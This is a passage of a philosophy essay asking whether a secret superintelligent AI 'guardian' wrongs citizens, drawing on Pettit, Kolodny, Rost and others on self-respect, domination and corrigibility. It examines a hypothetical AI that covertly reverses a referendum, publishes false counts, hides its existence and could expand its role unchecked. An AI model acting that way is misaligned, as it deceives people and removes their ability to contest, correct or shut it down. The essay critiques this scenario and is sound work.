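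The woman can still need equal citizenship even if she respects herself without it, although its purpose is to support self-respect. A smoke alarm's only purpose is to warn people of fires, yet a tenant whose landlord installs a dummy alarm lacks something she is entitled to even if the building never burns. Equal citizenship likewise protects people in situations that may never arise. If a neighbor told the woman that her opinion counted for nothing, she could answer that her vote counted as much as his. Under a correcting guardian, that answer would still reassure her, but it would leave out that neither vote counted unless the guardian approved of the result.

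This argument depends on whether justice concerns goods such as rights and public standing or only how well people's lives go, not on whether an unnoticed loss makes her life worse. Someone who thinks that justice distributes well-being, and that well-being consists entirely of experience, will deny that she lacks anything. Rawls rejects that view of what justice distributes, so on his account she can be deprived of something even if nobody notices.

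The guardian has also wronged her only if it violated a claim she had against it. Feinberg's strict sense of harm requires both a setback to someone's interests and a wrong, and either can occur without the other. A man who secretly crosses his neighbor's field violates her property rights, though he may damage nothing she cares about. Similarly, a correcting guardian that publishes a false count deceives voters who had a claim to an honest one, whether or not this makes their lives worse.

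The guardian might reply that it had to act because the voters were about to persecute a minority. In Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He is justified, but he still owes the owner compensation. Similarly, even if the guardian was right to save the minority's places of worship, it owes the voters an explanation, which a hidden guardian never gives. Secrecy may therefore add a wrong to an intervention that was justified when it happened.

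An idle guardian has altered nothing and told no lies, so it is harder to say which of the citizens' claims it has violated. It may owe them the truth about its power, but a duty to disclose needs more justification than a duty not to falsify elections.

### What self-respect is

Wronging someone means failing to respect her, but it doesn't necessarily make her respect herself less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people find it difficult to respect themselves if others don't respect them. In the guardian's republic, however, citizens may never find out about the disrespect. Whether their self-respect could suffer without their noticing depends on what self-respect is.

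"Two Kinds of Respect" (Darwall, 1977) distinguishes recognition respect from appraisal respect, and the distinction also applies to people's attitudes toward themselves. A woman has recognition respect for herself if the fact that she is a person limits what she will do for money and what treatment she will accept. A hidden guardian doesn't change this. Appraisal respect depends on a judgment of merit, so it can rest on bad evidence. The members of the careless election board may think better of their work than they should, but having too much appraisal self-respect is not what people usually mean by damaged self-respect.

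Thomas Hill, in "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), describes three people who seem to lack proper respect for themselves. A Black man in a racist society defers to white people because he believes his place is below theirs. Another man thinks he deserves other people's contempt for his failings. A wife always gives way to her husband because she considers this her proper role. Hill argues that servile people either misunderstand their moral rights or place too little value on them.

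A citizen who doesn't know about a guardian need not be servile. She knows that she has a right to an equal say, and she would object if she saw anyone taking it away. She is mistaken only about whether she actually has that say, which is no more servile than failing to notice a burglary. A forming guardian could make citizens servile, however, if it raised them to think that ordinary people should defer to powerful protectors. They would then misunderstand their rights even before a protector asked them to give anything up.

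Kantian philosophers also connect self-respect with conduct toward others. Zhao (2026), in *Self-Respect Is Incomplete Without Respect for Others*, argues that a self-respecting person's regard for her own dignity is inseparable from how she relates to others. If so, the citizens who voted to close a minority's places of worship fell short in self-respect by voting that way. The guardian didn't cause that failure, but by reversing the result it spared them consequences that might have led some of them to regret their vote.

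Stephen Massey asked in a 1983 article whether self-respect is a moral or a psychological concept. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) explains that, on a subjective view, people have self-respect if they value themselves by their own standards of worth. On an objective view, self-respect requires particular attitudes or actions, whatever a person's own standards are. Hill's deferential wife might meet her own standards, so she could have self-respect on the subjective view but lack it on the objective one.

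The guardian's citizen seems to have self-respect on both views, because she meets her own standards and has the right attitudes toward her rights. An objective view would count against her only if it also required true beliefs about her position. But then, strangely, if two sisters thought and behaved identically and a bank had secretly cheated one of them, she would have less self-respect than her sister.

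Bernard Boxill argued in "Self-Respect and Protest" (1976) that self-respecting people want to know that they respect themselves, and that they need evidence for this. Someone who pretends to be servile to avoid trouble may eventually wonder whether he is still pretending. By protesting, he openly affirms that he has rights, which gives him the evidence he needs even if his protest cannot end the injustice.

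A correcting guardian can deprive people of occasions to protest. If the true referendum result had stood, members of the religious minority could have marched against it and gained evidence of their self-respect. They can still protest against rude officials and unfair employers. Their failure to protest against the guardian shouldn't make anyone doubt their self-respect, because they don't know it exists. Boxill's argument therefore suggests that a guardian may reduce citizens' evidence of their self-respect without reducing the self-respect itself.

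In "Real Self-Respect and Its Social Bases", Schemmel (2018) questions the common assumption that self-respect depends on continuous just recognition by others. He describes self-respect as a capacity for self-orientation that is robust under adversity. He takes its social bases to be the motivational and epistemic resources people need to develop and maintain that robustness. How a person feels in comfortable circumstances is therefore weak evidence of how much self-respect she has.

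Two citizens might feel equally sure of their worth but react differently if they learned about the guardian. One would conclude that she had never mattered, and the other would demand to know why nobody had asked her. On Schemmel's account, the second citizen has robust self-respect now, even if she never hears of the guardian, because it doesn't depend on the secret being kept. The first citizen's self-respect does depend on the secret, which hides this weakness but doesn't remove it.

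This is a serious problem for Calvin's argument that secrecy protects people's pride. A guardian concerned about citizens' self-respect could help the weaker ones develop the capacity Schemmel describes, perhaps by leaving them political setbacks they could learn to handle. A correcting guardian that removes those setbacks may hinder that development. It also withholds knowledge citizens need, since someone who directs her life by her own judgment needs a roughly accurate idea of the position she is judging from. Lacking that knowledge matters a great deal to a woman deciding whether to give ten years to politics, though it may matter little to a surgeon planning an operation.

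### Self-respect that rests on a mistake

People with damaged self-respect may stop voicing their opinions, put up with insults or abandon projects they used to value. Citizens of the guardian's republic need not do any of these things. Their self-respect can be intact even though it rests partly on false beliefs.

*Happiness and Ignorance* (Blog of the APA, 2018) discusses a similar problem about happiness. Eve, a professor, works hard for her department and university because she is confident that this will earn her tenure. She has published little, and when the department turns her down, she is furious and miserable. She had still been happy there before the decision, though her happiness depended on a mistake. A citizen's self-respect can likewise be real even if it rests on a mistake.

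How much a person's self-respect depends on the mistake varies. A nurse may respect herself because she thinks every human being has equal worth, a belief that remains true under any guardian. A careless election official may respect herself mainly for a record that the guardian produced. A teacher may be proud to belong to a people who govern themselves. If they learned the truth, the nurse might be angry but would have no reason to think less of herself. The official would have to find something else to be proud of. The teacher would have to reconsider what kind of country he lived in and what part he had played in it.

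If they never learn the truth, the official and the teacher are like a homeowner with a defective title. She can live in the house as comfortably as anyone and may die there without hearing from the rightful owner. Her confidence as a homeowner is intact, but she lacks the ownership that was supposed to justify it.

Whether the teacher lacks what he thinks he has depends on what the guardian does. If it reverses votes, he is wrong to think that his people govern themselves. If it has never intervened, he may be right about every election his country has held and still be wrong to think that nobody stands above its citizens.

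## Whether being secretly ruled lowers citizens' standing

If something does stand above the teacher and his fellow citizens, they may object to being in that position, rather than to how they feel or what it does to them. Two contemporary philosophers differ on what makes such a position bad. Philip Pettit objects to living under another agent's unchecked power, while Niko Kolodny objects to being another person's inferior. Their views give different results for a hidden guardian.

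### The kindly master

Pettit takes his idea of freedom from the Roman republic. In an interview with Persuasion, he explains that for the Romans, having a master made a person unfree. Their example was a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave might do as he pleased all his life, but only because his master let him.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that an agent dominates someone's choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interference, for Pettit, means removing an option, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets her say what she likes at election time.

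No one can be secure against every slight, so Pettit asks whether people are secure enough in their basic liberties, such as speaking, associating and moving house, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy /Justice 146* traces this image to his 1997 book *Republicanism* and connects it with poise, such as how someone enters a room or holds another's gaze. But because the test is whether people have good reason for fear or deference, a free woman who looks at the floor out of shyness can still pass it, while a slave brave enough to stare his master down does not.

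Pettit thinks domination is usually a matter of common awareness, meaning that everyone can see it and can see that others see it. But a person can be dominated without knowing it. If she later learns that somebody had power over her basic liberties for a time, she will realize that she wasn't fully free then. The dominating agent, however, must know about its power.

An idle guardian therefore dominates citizens even though none of them bows to it or tries to please it. They can look one another in the eye, but they live as they do only because the guardian allows it. Pettit's account requires that the guardian know its own power, so an AI system with access to every power station and voting machine in a country would not dominate the citizens until it worked out what it could do with that access. Oddly, nothing in their lives would change at that moment.

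Kolodny has complained that republicans worry about mere possibilities. Pettit replies by distinguishing an actual agent's power to interfere from the possibility that such an agent might one day exist. A republic whose engineers could someday build a guardian is not yet under one. Its citizens have reason to worry about how likely interference is, as do people under an existing guardian, but only the latter also have reason to object to the guardian's power. They still have reason to object even if the guardian is so reliably benevolent that they have almost no reason to worry about interference.

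How serious this objection is depends partly on how much we can learn from the example of the kindly master. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning each is wrong for many reasons. The kindly master's slave has to keep him in a good mood, may have to put up with the neighbors' contempt, and knows his master could sell him. None of this is true of citizens under an idle guardian. They are dominated under Pettit's definition, but the kindly master example, which makes that definition attractive, gets some of its force from features their situation lacks.

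Citizens have more to object to in a correcting guardian, because it also interferes. When it altered the count of the referendum on closing a minority's places of worship, it replaced the result the voters had chosen and misrepresented how they had voted.

### Protection that nobody notices

The correcting guardian could defend itself with one of Pettit's own ideas. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make someone immune to a disease just by being in the blood. Laws that restrain the powerful likewise protect the weak, whether or not the weak notice. The guardian restrains the majority in much the same way, so the majority no longer has the power to close the minority's places of worship.

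A hidden guardian can therefore reduce domination among citizens. But Pettit adds that whoever protects citizens from one another may come to dominate them all, so they also need protection from their protector. He thinks citizens can control a state by choosing who governs and by contesting decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. The system works well enough if people who dislike a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, have good reason to think it was just tough luck, meaning that a properly working system would have produced it even if the authorities had borne them no ill will.

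The voters who wanted to close the places of worship believe that they lost through tough luck, but they would have won if the system had operated properly. They lost because an agent they could not control disagreed with them. The true result would also have failed this test, because the minority would have lost its places of worship through other people's hostility. A court ruling that saved the buildings would have passed, because it would have been part of the system's proper operation.

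### Whether citizens have a superior

Kolodny thinks people are troubled by masters because of inferiority. According to Wilson's (2024) review of his 2023 book, *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny argues that we have claims against being subordinate to others in a social hierarchy. Such hierarchies consist of inequalities in power, authority, or regard, which includes respect and courtesy. These inequalities are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if they are brief, easy to escape, or limited in scope, or if the people involved are equals in some other recognized relationship.

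Kolodny does not extend these claims to artificial rulers. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he writes that relations of inferiority hold only between individual, natural persons. He thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether someone is the equal or the inferior of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) repeats the restriction in a reply to critics. Kolodny also defines one kind of freedom as simply having no master, which even a solitary hermit has. If only a natural person can be a master, citizens under an artificial guardian have this freedom too.

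Citizens also keep their equality with one another. Pettit reports that Kolodny counts two voters as having equal influence if their votes would have the same chance of being decisive, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. In the republic with fifty referendums, voters had equal influence in all fifty, because each had the same small chance of being decisive on the forty questions the guardian left open and no chance on the other ten.

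Van Wietmarschen (2021), in *What is social hierarchy?*, gives a different reason for thinking that citizens have no superior. He argues that hierarchies consist of social norms that require people to value those in some positions more than those in others. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, Elizabeth Bennet is supposed to feel honored when Lady Catherine de Bourgh notices her. Power alone does not give anyone a rank, because in almost any relationship each person has some power over the other. Citizens cannot be expected to feel honored by a guardian that nobody has heard of, so on this account the guardian has no rank, even if it is a person.

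The citizens' position changes if humans control the guardian. Kolodny allows that someone can be inferior to each member of a group because of the power its members share, as when a family owns a slave together. If two engineers could tell the guardian which election results to change, every citizen would be subject to two people with vastly more power. Wilson explains that Kolodny wants the people to be able to choose high officials, overrule them and give them directions that the officials actually follow. Citizens couldn't do any of this with engineers whose role they didn't know about.

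It is less clear whether secrecy would keep the engineers from being the citizens' superiors. Pettit reads Kolodny as holding that inferiority exists only if the people involved are aware of it. On this reading, citizens who never learned about the engineers would not be inferior to them. But if they did find out, they would surely complain about the years before the discovery as well as those after it. That complaint makes more sense if they had been the engineers' inferiors all along.

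Kolodny's restriction to natural persons also seems less secure for a superintelligent AI than for a corporation. A corporation can converse with someone, form a low opinion of her judgment and overrule her for her own good only through its staff, whereas a guardian could do all of this itself. Suppose that citizens discovered their guardian and first took it for a machine, but then learned that it was a long-lived creature from another planet. If only natural persons can be superiors, they might have to conclude that they had been its inferiors, although a machine could have treated them in the same way. A defender of the restriction could answer that inferiority is a concern about rank among humans, but then the creature would not be our superior either.

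### Equals or wards

Even if Kolodny is right that citizens have no superior, the guardian may still have lowered their standing by making them equal only as wards, people whose affairs someone else manages for their own good. Children in a well-run orphanage may have the same beds, the same meals and the same say in what games they play. None of them ranks above another, but the staff decide everything important. Citizens of a republic are supposed to be equals who also have the final say.

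Equal citizenship therefore has two parts, parity and shared authority. Under a guardian, citizens keep their parity, because none of them has more rights or influence than another, but they lose some or all of their shared authority. Comparing citizens with one another does not reveal this loss, because it is the same for everyone, and treating them all alike does not make them self-governing.

Kolodny recognizes something like this authority when he discusses elected representatives. If they pursue a policy that nobody could plausibly interpret as the people's will, the policy may be correct, and even what they should do on balance, but it is not democratic. The guardian's rescue of the minority was likewise a good decision that the people did not make.

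It matters which part of equal citizenship a person's self-respect depends on. A cleaner who draws confidence from having the same public status as any banker still has that status. But if she is proud that she and the banker answer only to their fellow citizens, she is mistaken, even if the guardian never acts.

### Six tests for a more capable authority

The orphanage staff can answer to a court or a ministry for their decisions, and the children will one day be old enough to judge them. The people ruled by a superintelligent guardian may never be able to judge it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens cannot contest a decision or judge a ruler's record if they cannot understand it.

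Rost tests this idea on an imaginary superintelligent AI with a role in government. A constitution limits the AI to certain tasks, such as monitoring catastrophic risks, and leaves everything else to human institutions. Those institutions can suspend or replace the AI and must periodically decide whether to reauthorize it. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

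The AI fails four tests structurally, meaning that it would fail them however people built it. Rost thinks better institutions might repair two of these failures. Courts could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AI systems could check one another so that society didn't depend on just one. The other two failures concern non-domination and public reason, which requires a ruler to justify its power in terms citizens can assess. Rost thinks these need new theory, because theorists have never had to explain how people could assess reasons that no human mind can follow, or contest a ruler that far surpasses them. He thinks technical progress might help with the remaining two tests, accountability and corrigibility.

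Rost's AI is one that everybody knows about. The table adds what changes if it is secret.

| Test | A known authority, according to Rost | What secrecy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can it justify its power to citizens? | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding | It gives no reasons, even simple ones |
| Accountability: can people question and sanction it? | Overseers may be unable to judge it, though better technology might help | It has no overseers for technology to help |
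| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this | Nobody knows that there is anything to shut down |
| Non-domination: can people contest its power? | They have a right to override it, but may be unable to use it | They have no such right |
| Subsidiarity: does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | Its role tends to grow, though courts might limit it | It has no agreed role for a court to enforce |
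| Resilience: can society cope if it fails? | Society may depend on one system, though several could check one another | Citizens can't prepare for its failure |

A hidden guardian can avoid some of the problems of a known one. Rost expects legislatures to hand a known AI more and more work because it does the work so well, but they can't do this with a guardian they have never heard of. Citizens who think they are on their own may also keep up skills and institutions that they would otherwise neglect, which could help them if the guardian failed. But the guardian could still expand its own role, and nobody would know enough to object.

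Secrecy would be a problem even if the guardian were no cleverer than its citizens. Anyone could then understand its reason for altering the referendum, but voters can't assess a reason they never hear. New theory of the kind Rost wants might one day justify a known ruler whose reasoning nobody could follow, perhaps because people could judge it by its results. Such a theory would not justify a hidden ruler in the same way, because people can't judge the results of interventions they don't know about.

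Rost also suggests that structural constraints might prevent domination if they made arbitrary interference impossible however capable the AI was. For example, a hidden shielding guardian whose design let it destroy engineered viruses but made it unable to affect elections, speech or courts would have little power over citizens' basic liberties, whether or not they knew about it. But if the guardian could remove the constraint whenever it liked, those liberties would still depend on its good intentions.

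Rost took his tests from democratic and republican theory, and one objection is that an authority defined as far beyond human understanding was bound to do badly on them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability because legislators can question them and replace their leaders, even when the banks' reasoning is obscure. This shows that an institution can pass the tests, but not that they are the right tests for a superhuman ruler. Rost concedes that some of the failures may reveal limits in the theories instead of faults in the AI. That concession does little to defend a hidden guardian, since even someone who would accept rule by a wiser being might expect to know about it.

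### Nobody to dismiss

Secrecy mainly deprives citizens of any chance to contest or dismiss their ruler. Pettit explains that a people can control a government without being a single organized body, because its members have ready-made plans to follow. They know when to vote, how to bring a case to court and how to organize a protest, and each can expect others to do their part. He compares them to drivers who avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road.

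A people may have no plan for removing a despot, even one who would fall if they all stopped paying taxes at once. But because they know about him, they can start to make one. Citizens under a hidden guardian can't, because they don't know it exists, and the plans they already have don't affect it. They can vote out a government every four years, but this brings them no closer to removing the guardian, which decides whether the vote stands.

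A known ruler also has to worry about whether people accept its rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that people subject to a power believe it is exercised rightfully. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Abiri points to social media companies, which gave many more people the means to publish and organize but still faced public anger over who had given them the right to set rules for speech.

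A hidden guardian would never face such a crisis, because citizens would credit its work to their elected government. Their acceptance of that government would help the guardian rule. Abiri wants institutions that the public already recognizes to write the rules for AI, explain them in familiar ways and give people a real chance to challenge decisions. A guardian could not do any of this without revealing itself.

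### Dependence on nature and on God

People can't dismiss the weather any more than they can dismiss a hidden guardian. They have always depended on rain, harvests and the absence of plagues without thinking that this made them anyone's wards. Calvin makes a similar point in answer to Byerley in Asimov's story. She might ask why dependence on a guardian should lower people's standing if dependence on nature doesn't.

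Pettit can answer this, because he distinguishes not depending on another's will from not depending on anything. A farmer depends on rain but isn't subject to its will, because rain has none. Nature can still expose people to domination. Someone born with little capacity to earn a living may have to accept whatever terms a rich neighbor offers. On Pettit's view, she can complain to the state if it fails to help her, but she has no complaint against nature.

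Like the neighbor, the guardian counts as an agent in Pettit's sense because it pursues goals across varied circumstances and is guided by how it represents those circumstances. It does not need feelings or consciousness for this. A device that could only destroy viruses, and did so automatically, would be more like a natural immunity. But even a team that follows fixed plans can dominate people, as lifeguards would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

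God is a harder comparison, because believers think of God as an agent who chooses and could intervene in anything. Few of them feel this lowers their standing as citizens. One explanation is that God is equally above everyone, but so is the guardian, and this shows only that citizens remain equal to one another. A strict republican might accept that God, if God exists, dominates everyone. Many believers already call God their lord and master, and they think this fitting because God made them and is perfectly good.

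A guardian that people built, or that came across them, cannot claim their obedience on the ground that it made them. A forming guardian might claim to have made their characters, but parents and teachers also help shape character without gaining a right to rule people as adults. Perfect goodness would not be enough to justify the guardian's rule either. A perfectly just guardian would still have to choose among many just policies, and if it made those choices too, citizens would have no say even where several answers were acceptable.

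Believers can also address God. In the Bible, Abraham argues against the destruction of Sodom, and Job demands to know why he is suffering. Believers know whom they want an answer from, whether or not anyone hears them. Kant and Hick thought that God might have good reason to leave us uncertain of his existence, but people who are uncertain can still pray and protest. Citizens who have never suspected that they have a guardian can't appeal to it or argue with it.

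Unlike a drought, the guardian could explain what it has done, listen to objections and change its mind. A guardian that has never intervened would have no interventions to explain, but it could still explain why it keeps its power and why it keeps that power secret.
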